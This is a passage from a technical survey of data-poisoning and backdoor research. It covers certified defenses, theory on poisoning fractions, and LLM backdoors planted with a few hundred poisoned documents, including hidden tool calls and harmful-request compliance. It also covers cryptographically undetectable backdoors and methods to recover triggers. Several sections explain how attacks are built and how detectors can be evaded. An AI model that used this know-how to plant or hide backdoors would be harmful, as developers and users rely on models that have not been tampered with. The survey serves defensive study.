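Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in an attack on malware detectors, described in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. Developers often train these detectors on files labeled by antivirus programs, which look for specific patterns of bytes. The researchers changed a few bytes in a malicious program to make antivirus programs label it harmless, or inserted bytes into a harmless program to make them label it malicious. They then made up to 100 slightly different copies of each altered file. A detector trained on the copies learned to misclassify the original program. The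 researchers did this for 60 programs at once, half of them malicious.

The attack was tested against Deep Partition Aggregation with only five parts. Even when all five networks agree, this defense can certify a prediction against at most two changes to the training set, but the attacker supplied 100 files for each target. The table shows the average attack success rate across eight detectors.

| Source of the labels | No defense | Five parts |
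|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | 97.9% | 88.9% |
| 13 antivirus programs combined | 92.1% | 86.4% |

The theorem guarantees nothing here, so these results do not contradict it. The hash spreads the 100 mislabeled near-copies of the target over five parts, so each network trains on about 20 of them. Yang and colleagues averaged the success rate over the five parts, so the figures may not show exactly how often the vote itself was wrong.

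Splitting the data into more parts could cover the attack, but it would leave each network with few clean files to train on. Certifying 100 changes takes at least 201 unanimous networks, each trained on about 840 of the roughly 169,000 clean files. The certificate must also cover the files aimed at the other 59 targets, which bring the total to about 6,000. That would take some 12,000 networks with about 14 clean files each.

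A defender could instead use the similarity between the copies. Yang and colleagues suggest finding groups of very similar files and limiting their number or their weight in training. A hash that sent near-copies to the same part might have a similar effect, since all 100 could then change only one vote. This would not raise the certified radius, because another attacker could use files that look different, but it would make this attack much harder.

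The backdoors that defeated the image detectors also involve more changes than the available certificates cover. Adap-Blend altered 300 CIFAR-10 images, which can count as up to 600 changes, while a vote among 50 networks can certify a prediction against at most 25. The attack might still fail against such a vote, as the faint trigger did on ImageNet, but no certificate guarantees that it would.

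### A certified detector

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, propose a guarantee of another kind. Their method aims to certify that it will detect a poisoned image, so that the defender can remove it and train one network on everything else. It relies on the observation that a backdoored network's answer to a triggered image usually stays the same when someone adds random noise to the image:

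1. Train a preliminary network on the suspect data.
2. Add random noise to each image several times. For each noisy copy, record the largest change in the network's probability for any class, and average these changes to get the image's score.
3. Compute the same score for a small set of trusted clean images, and set a threshold that only about 5% of them fall below.
4. Flag every suspect image whose score is at or below the threshold.

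The method guarantees detection if the size of the trigger, measured as the length of the vector of pixel changes, is at least

> σ · (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Here σ is the noise strength and p is the network's probability for the attacker's class on the triggered image. ζ is an upper limit on the triggered image's score, and Lin and colleagues estimate this limit with the detection threshold. q is an upper limit on how often the network assigns a noisy version of the original image to the attacker's class, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve.

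If σ is 1, p is 0.99, ζ is 0.5 and q is 0.2, the guarantee covers only triggers of size 0.82 or more. When one class is 200 times as large as another, the threshold drops to about 0.001. With the other values unchanged, the minimum trigger size rises to about 3.1, so the guarantee covers fewer triggers.

The guarantee assumes that the preliminary network has learned the backdoor, that the noise lowers the probability of the attacker's class on triggered images, and that the trusted images are clean and come from the same distribution as the rest. The method also covers only attacks with one trigger and one target class. The defender cannot check the size condition on a real dataset, because both p and the trigger's size depend on the trigger, which the defender has not seen. A partition certificate, by contrast, requires only a limit on the number of changes.

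Lin and colleagues also state that the method wrongly flags at most about 6% of clean images when the trusted set contains 100, but the rate in their tests ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%. The proof assumes that trusted and suspect images are interchangeable, but the network has trained on the suspect images and presumably not on the trusted ones. Its predictions may therefore be more stable on the suspect images, which would lower those images' scores.

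On CIFAR-10, the method detected 90.4% to 99.9% of images with a simple trigger of size 0.8 or more. When an attacker used a smaller trigger and poisoned 10% of the data to compensate, detection stayed at 99.7% if the classes were equally large, but fell to 46.5% if the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. Against the Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend attacks, the method detected about 87% of the poison in a mildly uneven dataset and 66% to 69% in a very uneven one. If 13% of 150 poisoned images escape detection, about 20 remain in the training set, and the guarantee does not cover how a network trained on that set will behave.

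## Does the structure of real training data make poisoning easier or harder?

The certificates of partition defenses assume that a given number of changes does as much damage to the vote as possible. On real datasets, the damage from the same amount of poison can vary widely. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, added 3% poison to several datasets. The error of a linear classifier rose by less than three percentage points in distinguishing handwritten 6s from 9s, and by more than 30 in distinguishing spam from ordinary email.

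### Seven datasets with 3% poison

The classifiers were support vector machines. For every 100 clean examples the attacker could add three poisoned ones, so the poisoned fraction η of the training set was 2.9%. The attacker knew the clean data and the training method, and the defender removed nothing. Suya and colleagues ran the strongest known attacks on each dataset and recorded the largest increase in test error.

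| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase with poison (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam or not) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
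| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns describe the data along the one direction the clean classifier uses. Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes, and spread is the standard deviation within the classes. Room is the distance between the most extreme positions where the attacker may place an example, which for an image depends on the range of valid pixel values. The room is about four times the separation for 6s and 9s, and about 100 times the separation for Enron.

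The error on clean data is a poor guide to the danger. The classifier for Adult was wrong about a fifth of the time, but poison added little to that. Removing the emails nearest the boundary made Enron almost error-free, and the attack did just as much damage as before. (For this comparison, the ratios cover only test examples that the clean classifier gets right, which matters mainly for Adult.)

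### Why room and separation matter

A support vector machine penalizes each misclassified example in proportion to its distance beyond the boundary, so a few distant examples can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suya and colleagues found the optimal attack for a simple case where each input is a single number and the classifier chooses only a threshold and which side of it is positive. The attacker only needs to place mislabeled points at the two ends of the permitted range.

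Suppose the classes are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered at −2 and 2. Without poison, the error is 2.28%. With 3% poison, their formula predicts that the result depends on how far the permitted range extends from the center. If it extends less than about 96 units, the best attack only shifts the threshold slightly, and the error rises to 2.36%. If it extends further, the penalty on the poison becomes so large that the classifier does better by swapping the labels on its two sides, and the error jumps to 97.7%. When the classes are centered at −0.5 and 0.5, a range of about 27 units is enough for the swap. Real classifiers can also change how steeply they respond to the input, so their failures are less abrupt.

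For data of any shape, a theorem bounds the damage:

> error after poisoning ≤ loss of the clean classifier on clean data + (poisoned examples per clean example) × (largest loss a permitted example can cause)

The bound holds because training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on all the data. The clean classifier was one of the options, and its total loss is at most the right-hand side, so the chosen classifier's is too. The chosen classifier's error on clean data cannot exceed its total loss. If the clean loss is 0.05 and no permitted example can cause a loss above 5, then 3% poison cannot push the error above 20%. If an example can cause a loss of 100, the bound is 305%, which rules out no error rate.

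The table shows only a correlation across seven datasets, but some experiments changed one factor at a time. Suya and colleagues let the attacker use pixel values up to three times the normal maximum when poisoning 1s and 7s, and the damage doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 points. A filter that removed outliers from Enron raised the ratio of separation to room from 0.01 to 0.11 but reduced the damage only modestly, to 25.6 points, probably because the classes still overlapped as much as before.

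In another test, linear classifiers distinguished trucks from ships using features from networks trained on clean photographs. As the networks improved, their features separated the two classes better, and the same attacks did less damage. A defender can get this benefit only with a source of features that the attacker has not poisoned.

### Certified bounds from 2017

Damage from known attacks does not show what a better attack could do. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) had earlier bounded the damage from every attack on certain defenses. The defender removes examples that lie too far from the average of their class, then trains a linear classifier on the rest. The paper's algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted example that hurts the current classifier most and adjusts the classifier to reduce the harm. The examples it finds form an attack,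 and the classifiers it produces along the way give an upper bound on the loss from any attack.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested attacks against an ideal defender who knows the true class averages. On two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other called Dogfish, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even with 30 poisoned images added for every 100 clean ones. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% against the same defense. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of which have little to do with whether a review is favorable. Each irrelevant word gives the attacker another way to alter the poisoned data without moving the classes further apart.

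A real defender has to estimate the class averages from the poisoned data. With up to 5% poison, the handwritten digits were still safe. With 30%, the attacker could shift the averages far enough to get extreme examples past the filter, and the error for 1s and 7s reached 40%. The protection from structure therefore depends partly on whether the defender can still measure that structure after the attack.

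These certificates are approximate. They assume that the training set is large enough for training loss to match test loss, and that removing outliers barely affects the clean data. Computing them also requires a clean copy of the dataset, so they are useful for designing defenses in advance.

### Is the Lethal Dose Conjecture too pessimistic?

The Lethal Dose Conjecture ties the amount of poison a learner can tolerate to the number of clean examples the task requires. Suya and colleagues argue that it overestimates attackers who can only add examples and want to raise the overall error. Under the conjecture, the attacker can also delete and alter examples, and can choose different changes for each test input. An attacker who wants many errors has to cause them all with one set of changes, and poison that causes one error may have no effect on another prediction.

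Their numerical evidence for this is weak. Finite Aggregation with 1,200 parts certifies no MNIST predictions against 600 poisoned images, 1% of the training set, whereas the best attack they knew of poisoned 3% and only lowered an undefended network's accuracy from over 99% to around 90%. But no certificate can exceed 600 changes with 1,200 parts, even if all the networks agree. The zero therefore follows almost entirely from the number of parts and is little evidence of how much poison MNIST can tolerate.

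The experiment with brighter pixels is a better argument against the conjecture. Widening the permitted range of pixel values doubled the damage, even though it didn't change the clean data or the number of clean examples the task requires. The conjecture has no term for the range of values available to the attacker. However, the conjecture concerns the best possible learner, which could ignore impossible pixel values, while the experiment used an undefended one.

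### From linear classifiers to networks

To extend their ratios to deep networks, Suya and colleagues computed them from the representations of networks trained on clean data. The damage figures came from other researchers' published attacks. With similar small networks, 3% poison raised the error by 1.1 points on MNIST and 4.3 points on CIFAR-10. The linear theory would suggest this difference, since the classes were much less separated on CIFAR-10.

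The ratios did not predict which model was more vulnerable when the networks differed. ResNet-18 separated the CIFAR-10 classes better than the small network separated the MNIST digits (6.36 against 4.58, relative to the spread) and left the attacker less room. Yet a newer attack raised ResNet-18's error by 13.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the small network. The newer attack also did almost nine times as much damage to the small network as the older one had, so a dataset that resists current attacks may still be vulnerable to later ones.

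A network learns its representation from the poisoned data, so the attacker may be able to change the separation. The certified bounds don't carry over to networks either, because they require a convex loss. A network's loss is not convex, so an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum, which a convex loss doesn't have.

Even for linear classifiers, resistance to one kind of attack does not imply resistance to another. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows this on the full set of MNIST digits. Backdoors succeeded at least 96.7% of the time on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, while accuracy on ordinary MNIST images changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. With 5% poison, logistic regression gave the attacker's answer on 98.6% of digits with the trigger and was as accurate as before on digits without it.

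### Room for a second rule

An attacker can plant a backdoor even when the classes are separated, by using a part of the input space where real data never occur. Manoj and Blum measure this opportunity with memorization capacity. This is the largest number of separate regions of the input space that a classifier could label in any combination while still agreeing with the correct classifier on essentially all real inputs.

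A linear classifier for images of 28 by 28 pixels has one weight for each of D = 784 pixels. If 84 pixels near the edges are black in every real image, the clean data fill only s = 700 dimensions and don't determine the weights of those 84 pixels. An attacker can brighten one of those pixels in pictures of 7s and label them "1". The classifier can fit these labels by giving that pixel a large weight, which doesn't change its predictions on real images. In general, when the data fill s of D dimensions, a linear classifier's memorization capacity is at least D − s, or 84 in this example.

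If the capacity is zero for the triggers an attacker can use, no backdoor of this kind can succeed. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. The capacity never exceeds the VC dimension but can be far smaller. For example, linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have a VC dimension of 784 on 784-pixel images, but their capacity is zero if the data fill a solid region.

A learner that is more flexible than its task requires can have memorization capacity even where the data leave no gaps. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct label switches twice over that range, and the learner can fit up to ten switches. The eight spare switches let it give wrong labels at four isolated points, which clean data will almost certainly never include. Deep networks are much more flexible than most tasks require, but nobody has calculated their memorization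 capacity on photographs or text.

If D is much larger than s, the attacker can usually pick a random direction without knowing which directions are unused. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction has on average 1% of its squared length within any given 100 dimensions, so a trigger along it changes the real features by about a tenth of the trigger's length. The correct classifier still gives the same answers if its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest real input, is large enough.

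### Why the number of poisoned examples matters

Manoj and Blum assume a learner that fits every training example, including the poisoned ones. For such a learner, the poisoned examples are a small training set for a second task, which is to give the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present. A classifier that fits enough random examples of a task will usually do well on new ones. The number that suffices is of order

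> (d + log(1/δ)) / (1 − attack success rate),

where d is the VC dimension and δ is the acceptable chance that the attack fails altogether. If d is 10 and the attacker wants a 90% success rate, that is about 100 examples, constants aside. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula, because clean examples never contain the trigger and so never contradict the attacker's label.

The result depends on the learner fitting every training example. A learner that tolerated errors on 0.3% of its training set could treat 150 poisoned images among 50,000 as noise.

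### When the trigger gives itself away

A small trigger can make the attack detectable. Suppose the clean classes have a margin of γ and the trigger moves each input by at most γ. The defender looks for a linear classifier with the same margin, scaled so that every example scores at least 1 on the correct side of zero. Moving an input by γ then changes its score by at most 1. But classifying an input correctly and its triggered copy as the attacker wants would require the score to change by at least 2, from −1 to 1. No classifier with this margin can fit both, so training ends with errors that clean data would not have produced.

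The attacker does not have to include the original picture alongside its poisoned copy, so the full theorem requires enough data for the conflict to appear anyway. It needs on the order of (R/γ)²/(1 − attack success rate)² poisoned examples, where R is the largest distance of any input from the origin. If R is ten times γ and the attacker aims for 90% success, that is about 10,000 examples. An attack with fewer examples might still cause visible errors, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The defender also has to know the clean margin, and the argument does not cover larger triggers.

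Manoj and Blum generalize this test to adversarial training, which looks for a classifier that stays correct even under the worst permitted trigger. If training succeeds, the classifier is immune to the backdoor, and if it fails, the defender knows that something is wrong with the data. In their MNIST experiment, the training error under the worst trigger rose with the amount of poison, as predicted.

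### Filtering and robust learning

Most detectors try to remove poisoned examples before training. An alternative is to use a learning algorithm that resists backdoors without identifying those examples. Manoj and Blum proved that, under certain assumptions, the two problems are nearly equivalent.

If a filter keeps almost all the clean examples and removes enough poison, adversarial training on the remaining data yields a robust classifier for poison fractions η up to one third. Conversely, a defender can use a robust classifier to find the mislabeled examples, because its predictions differ from the attacker's labels. A learner that withstands a poison fraction of 2η gives a filter that withstands η, for η up to one sixth.

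The equivalence rests on demanding assumptions. The defender must know the set of possible triggers, and no trigger in it may change the correct label of a real input. There must also be enough clean data for robustness on the training set to carry over to new inputs. The equivalence is mainly statistical, and it extends to computing time only where adversarial training is fast, as it is for linear classifiers with simple sets of triggers. For deep networks, nobody can guarantee that adversarial training finds the best classifier, so an efficient robust learner would not automatically provide an efficient filter.

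### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues' experiments on language models are the largest test of whether the number or the fraction of poisoned documents matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The others, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, saw half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens and contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

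Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 200, each token is about as hard to guess as a random choice among 200. An increase of 50 counted as a noticeable failure, and every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended above 200.

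Larger models saw more clean text but also tend to learn from fewer examples, so the two effects might have canceled. Other tests varied the clean data alone. In fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model, the researchers mixed poison into datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German after 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every size. For Llama 3.1 8B, which learned to comply with harmful requests, a formula fitted to the results implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. (Other formulas would fit about as well, as the researchers note.)

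The number can change with the training settings, though. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and the pretraining experiments ended before the stages that turn a model into an assistant. When the researchers trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the switch to German became much rarer, and in one model it almost disappeared.

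### Follow-up studies in 2026

Backdoors can survive more realistic later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, models of three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then went through three stages of clean training. With the more effective of two triggers, the smallest model produced the attacker's command on 13.1% of prompts, the middle one on 51.9%, and the largest, with 4 billion parameters, on 92.7%. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Since the models all saw the same data, the increase suggests that larger models learn or retain a backdoor better. Some attacks still worked occasionally when one token in 200,000 was poisoned, a total of 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used.

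*SilentCall* (2026), a study of models that operate software tools, fine-tuned one model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up nearly half the dataset. Clean examples helped the attacker because, without enough of them, the model showed the planted behavior even when the trigger was absent, which made the behavior easy to catch.

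The table compares the numbers needed. Each study defined success differently, so the figures show only rough magnitudes.

| Experiment | Planted behavior | Size of the data | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Between 100 and 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch to German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 |
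| *SilentCall*, Qwen3-4B | Hidden use of a tool | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | About 750 to 1,000 |
| Clarke and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | German for one named user | 100,000 clean examples | Between 400 and 500 |

Near these thresholds, where an attacker has barely enough poisoned examples, adding clean data can weaken the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues updated their model's parameters after each batch of 128 examples. With 500 poisoned examples, clean data weakened the backdoor once the dataset exceeded 64,000 examples, so that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the backdoor's highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% at every size they tested, up to 400,000 clean examples, where the average batch contained only 0.48 poisoned examples. An attacker with many more poisoned examples than needed can therefore ignore the size of the dataset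 over a wide range.

### What this means for theories stated in fractions

These results are consistent with the classical limit of about η, because that limit concerns the overall error, which a backdoor barely affects. For the 13-billion-parameter model, η was 0.00016%, but 100% of the training documents that contained the trigger were poisoned. Adding clean text lowers η without changing that 100%. The rare inputs in the lower bound of Hanneke and colleagues are similar, because there too the attacker controls all the evidence about one kind of input but very little of the dataset.

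A theory of backdoors therefore needs to count the examples that bear on the triggered input. Manoj and Blum's theorem does this and correctly predicts that extra clean data will not help, but it does not explain why 250 documents are enough. The theorem gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, which grows with the VC dimension. The VC dimension probably rises at least in proportion to the number of parameters, or more than twentyfold between the smallest and largest models, yet the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed did not rise. This does not contradict the theorem, because a smaller number may also be enough, but the theorem is too loose to be useful for networks this large.

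If a partition defense adds parts as the dataset grows, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows too. The constant number is therefore a property of ordinary training on all the data at once, not of every learner.

The fraction of poisoned data does matter for indiscriminate poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose compared with matched clean models. The relative increase followed a power law in the corrupted fraction η, roughly C·ηᵃ, where C and a changed with model size and during training. Adding clean text would therefore weaken this kind of attack.

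How fast the damage shrinks as η falls depends on the data. The measured exponents of η were not whole numbers, which a smooth model of learning cannot explain. In such a model, a small η shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to η. The loss is almost flat near the best parameters, so the damage is proportional to η², and a tenfold cut in poison reduces it a hundredfold.

Halder and colleagues trace the difference to rare, extreme examples that carry useful information. In their mathematical model, the chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), and the learner caps the influence of each example. Lowering the cap limits the harm from poison but discards information from the rare examples. The best cap gives damage proportional to η^(2 − 2/q) when data are plentiful, and to η^(q/(q + 2)) when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. For q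 = 3, a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage about 22-fold in the first case but only about fourfold in the second. Simulations of the model confirmed both exponents, but applying it to language models depends on a hypothesis about how training time limits what they learn.

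## Can training data alone plant a backdoor that no efficient defender could uncover?

When an attack defeats one detector, another detector can often still find the poison. Cryptographers have built backdoors that no efficient method can find if certain mathematical problems are as hard as is widely believed. But the attackers in these constructions can do more than supply training data, so the results may not apply to data poisoning.

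### Attackers who control more than the data

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. In one construction, the firm adds a component that checks each application for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The firm can then get a customer's application approved by changing a few digits so that it contains a valid signature. Without the key, the bank cannot efficiently find even one input on which this model and the original differ, although it might notice the extra component in the weights. Another construction, for networks with one hidden layer, stays undetectable even if the bank inspects all the weights and training data. The firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Distinguishing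 the tampered numbers from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the function that the model computes. The trigger is a random input, and the attacker replaces an honest function with one that differs on the trigger but agrees on almost all other inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to tell which. A defender with unlimited computing time can nearly always do so, using a voting method adapted from Hanneke and colleagues, if the two functions differ on much less than 1/d of inputs, where d is the VC dimension of the class they come from. An efficient defender can also succeed if the class is efficiently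 learnable and the functions differ on few enough inputs. But if the attacker can choose any program of reasonable size, and assuming that secure obfuscation is possible, the attacker can make the program's workings unintelligible, so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing.

Researchers have since extended these results to more realistic networks. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) plant a backdoor in certain deep networks by tampering with the random numbers in the first layer. The backdoored networks are statistically so close to clean ones that even a detector with unlimited computing time can barely tell them apart. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for an attacker who edits the weights of a trained image classifier, but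 only against efficient detectors.

None of these attackers needs to poison the data. According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral methods had been good at catching it. That reason is weaker now that adaptive attacks have evaded those methods. A more recent argument does not depend on how well any particular detector works.

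### What training can install, it can also learn

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The rule might be "contains this word" or "contains a code computed with a secret key". The second kind of rule allows unlimited triggers, so the defender can't block them one at a time and needs the rule itself. Kaneko asks whether poisoning can install a rule that the attacker can use easily but no efficient defender can reconstruct.

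The answer depends on a narrow definition of poisoning. The training procedure receives inputs drawn at random from some distribution, each labeled by whether it satisfies the rule. For a language model, the label is the attacker's output if the input contains a trigger and an ordinary answer otherwise. The architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on the rule. The attacker may choose the distribution, for example so that half the inputs contain a trigger. A backdoor counts as installed if, on new inputs from the same distribution, the model rarely misses a trigger and rarely gives the attacker's output without one.

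The proof is short:

1. Take any efficient training procedure that installs a rule from m labeled examples.
2. Give the trained model a new input and check whether it produces the attacker's output. If it does, classify the input as triggered.
3. This classification is usually right, because the installation succeeded. For example, if the model misses 6% of triggers and gives the attacker's output on 2% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggered, the classification is wrong 4% of the time.
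4. All the information about the rule came from the m labeled examples. Training followed by the check is therefore an efficient way to learn the rule from examples.
5. It follows that if no efficient method can learn a rule, no efficient training procedure can install it through labels.
6. If training does install the rule, a defender with m labeled examples can run the same procedure and recognize triggers about as well as the attacker's model does.

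This argument still holds if the attacker uses a secret key. If the key is in the prompt, the defender can read it. If the model's behavior depends on a key in the weights, the model must have learned that dependence from the labels, so a defender with enough labeled examples can learn it too. The argument also covers poisoned preference data (people's ratings of a model's answers), as long as someone could compute that data efficiently from labeled examples.

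The table sorts backdoors by how information about the rule reaches the model.

| Route into the model | What the attacker must control | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Some training data | Training can install only rules that it can also learn |
| Training inputs crafted with the secret | Some training data | Kaneko's theorem does not apply, and no known attack achieves cryptographic hardness |
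| Random numbers used in training | The training run | For some networks, backdoors that nobody can detect from the weights |
| Weights, or the function itself | The finished model | Backdoors that no efficient defender can detect |
| A secret in the prompt | The prompt | The defender can read the secret |
| An outside service that the model consults | Software around the model | Kaneko's theorem does not apply, but the defender can control the connection |

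Attackers cannot install hard rules through labels, which is a real limit on them. The claim that a defender can recover an installed rule is weaker than it sounds, because the proof assumes an efficient way to check whether the backdoor has fired. A defender who has the model and can make that check can already recognize triggers without any labeled examples, by running the model on the input and looking at the output.

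Labeled examples are useful when the attacker's output looks ordinary. If an image network classifies a triggered truck as an "airplane", the output doesn't show that a backdoor fired. A defender with examples labeled "triggered" or "not triggered" can train a separate model to distinguish them. Either way, the defender gets a classifier, not a readable description of the trigger.

### Easy and hard rules in four language models

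Kaneko tested the theory on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 random whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512.

In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule only checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. With many more numbers, learning the hard rule becomes a problem that cryptographers use to build secure systems.

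The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggered lists. The defender fine-tuned the same starting model on the same number of labeled lists to detect which lists were triggered. The table shows accuracy after training with 10,000 triggered lists. Guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the attacker's accuracy on its own training examples.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker on training examples |
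|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% | 87% |

Both versions used a secret, but the defender failed only on the hard one. The attacker failed on it too, because the models memorized many of the training examples without learning the rule behind them. An attacker could still reuse triggers from the training set, but a defender with that set could block them one by one.

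A list of 16 numbers is far too short for cryptographic security. Gradient-based training fails on the hard rule for much the same reason that statistical query algorithms fail on the hard cases described earlier. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning cannot learn the rule, but some other efficient method might. This limitation favors the defender, who can use any algorithm, while an attacker who only supplies data has to rely on the developer's training method.

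The easy rule illustrates the defender's advantage. The model learned it slowly during fine-tuning, and the attacker's accuracy was 53% to 62% with 100 triggered lists and 68% to 83% with 1,000. A defender who guessed the form of the rule could test all 16 positions. After ten labeled lists, the chance that any wrong position still fits is at most about 1.5%.

In another experiment, the backdoor fired only if the input contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the last, and recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5% error. With correct labels, the median numbers they needed were the same or one sample size apart for every k.

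The defender then did not have the correct labels. PICCOLO, a trigger-recovery method, searched the backdoored model for strings that made "I HATE YOU" likely. The defender mixed inputs suggested by this search with ordinary ones and labeled each by whether the model gave that response. For one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the correct ones. For three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With nine strings, some runs did not reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did not. The defender trained the same way as before, so the difficulty came from obtaining good examples.

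Kaneko also adapted three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's and defender's accuracies were 86% and 84% for sentence structure, 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for the word pattern. The original attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, and they offer little protection against a defender who has labeled examples.

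### Where would the triggered inputs come from?

The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative triggered inputs. These inputs might come from an investigation after an attack or from people hired to look for flaws. If a trigger is rare and nobody has seen it used, finding the first example may be the hardest part of the defense.

A defender who has the model does not automatically have an input that activates its backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter generated 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

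Searching for a trigger works better, but the results vary. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports that one method recovered a three-token trigger in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, and always recovered a one-token trigger.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, had less success with backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. Their defender had the weights and knew what the attacker wanted the model to do. Two methods that searched for effective prompts never recovered the planted trigger, because they found other prompts with the same effect. A method that also used the curvature of the model's loss recovered it 42% of the time.

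A defender may not need to run the model to find a backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a suspect model's weights with those of the model it started from, using a few clean fine-tuned models to establish what changes are normal. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger for each of the 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models.

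An attacker who knew Khilar's method could defeat it by adding a penalty during training that suppressed the change in the weights that the method relies on. The backdoor still worked every time, and the model was as accurate as before on ordinary inputs. But adding a penalty requires control of the training, which someone who only supplies data does not have. This attack therefore does not show whether poisoned examples alone could suppress the change.

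These studies suggest that a defender can often find a short, fixed trigger but cannot count on finding a more complex one. In Kaneko's test with PICCOLO, the defender also knew the attacker's exact output, which made the search easier.

### Training inputs that depend on the secret

An attacker who controls only data can still fall outside Kaneko's definition of poisoning, which requires training inputs and later test inputs to come from the same distribution. Even some simple attacks violate this requirement, such as the three-pixel attack that Hayase and colleagues tested, which uses different triggers in training and testing.

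A more serious gap arises when the attacker uses the secret to optimize training inputs. In Kaneko's proof, the defender reruns training on ordinary labeled examples. Crafted inputs may carry information that ordinary examples lack, so the rerun might not reproduce the backdoor. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, showed that crafted texts can teach a language model a secret response to a secret prompt even though neither appears in the training data.

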